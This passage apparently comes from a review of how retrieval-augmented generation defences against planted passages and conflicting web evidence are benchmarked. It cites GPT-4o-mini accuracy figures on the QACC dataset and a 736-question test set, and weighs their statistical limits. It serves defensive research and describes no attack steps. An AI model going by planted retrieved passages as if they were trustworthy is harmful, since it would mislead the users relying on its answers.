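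Few of the defences against planted passages have been tested on natural conflicts, but *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares several of them on 100 questions from QACC, a dataset of unambiguous questions whose Google results conflict. In September 2026, GPT-4o-mini answered 48% correctly with ordinary retrieval, 50% with Astute RAG and 59% with the paper's own method. Each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so Astute RAG's advantage over ordinary retrieval could easily be chance. Every QACC question also has only one correct answer, so a method loses no points for always picking a single answer.

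*From Evidence to Judgment* combines the two approaches. Its test set of 736 questions uses live web results for most categories and adds 100 hand-picked cases for conflicts that web searches do not reliably produce, such as facts that have since changed. Even so, only 37 of the questions involve misinformation.
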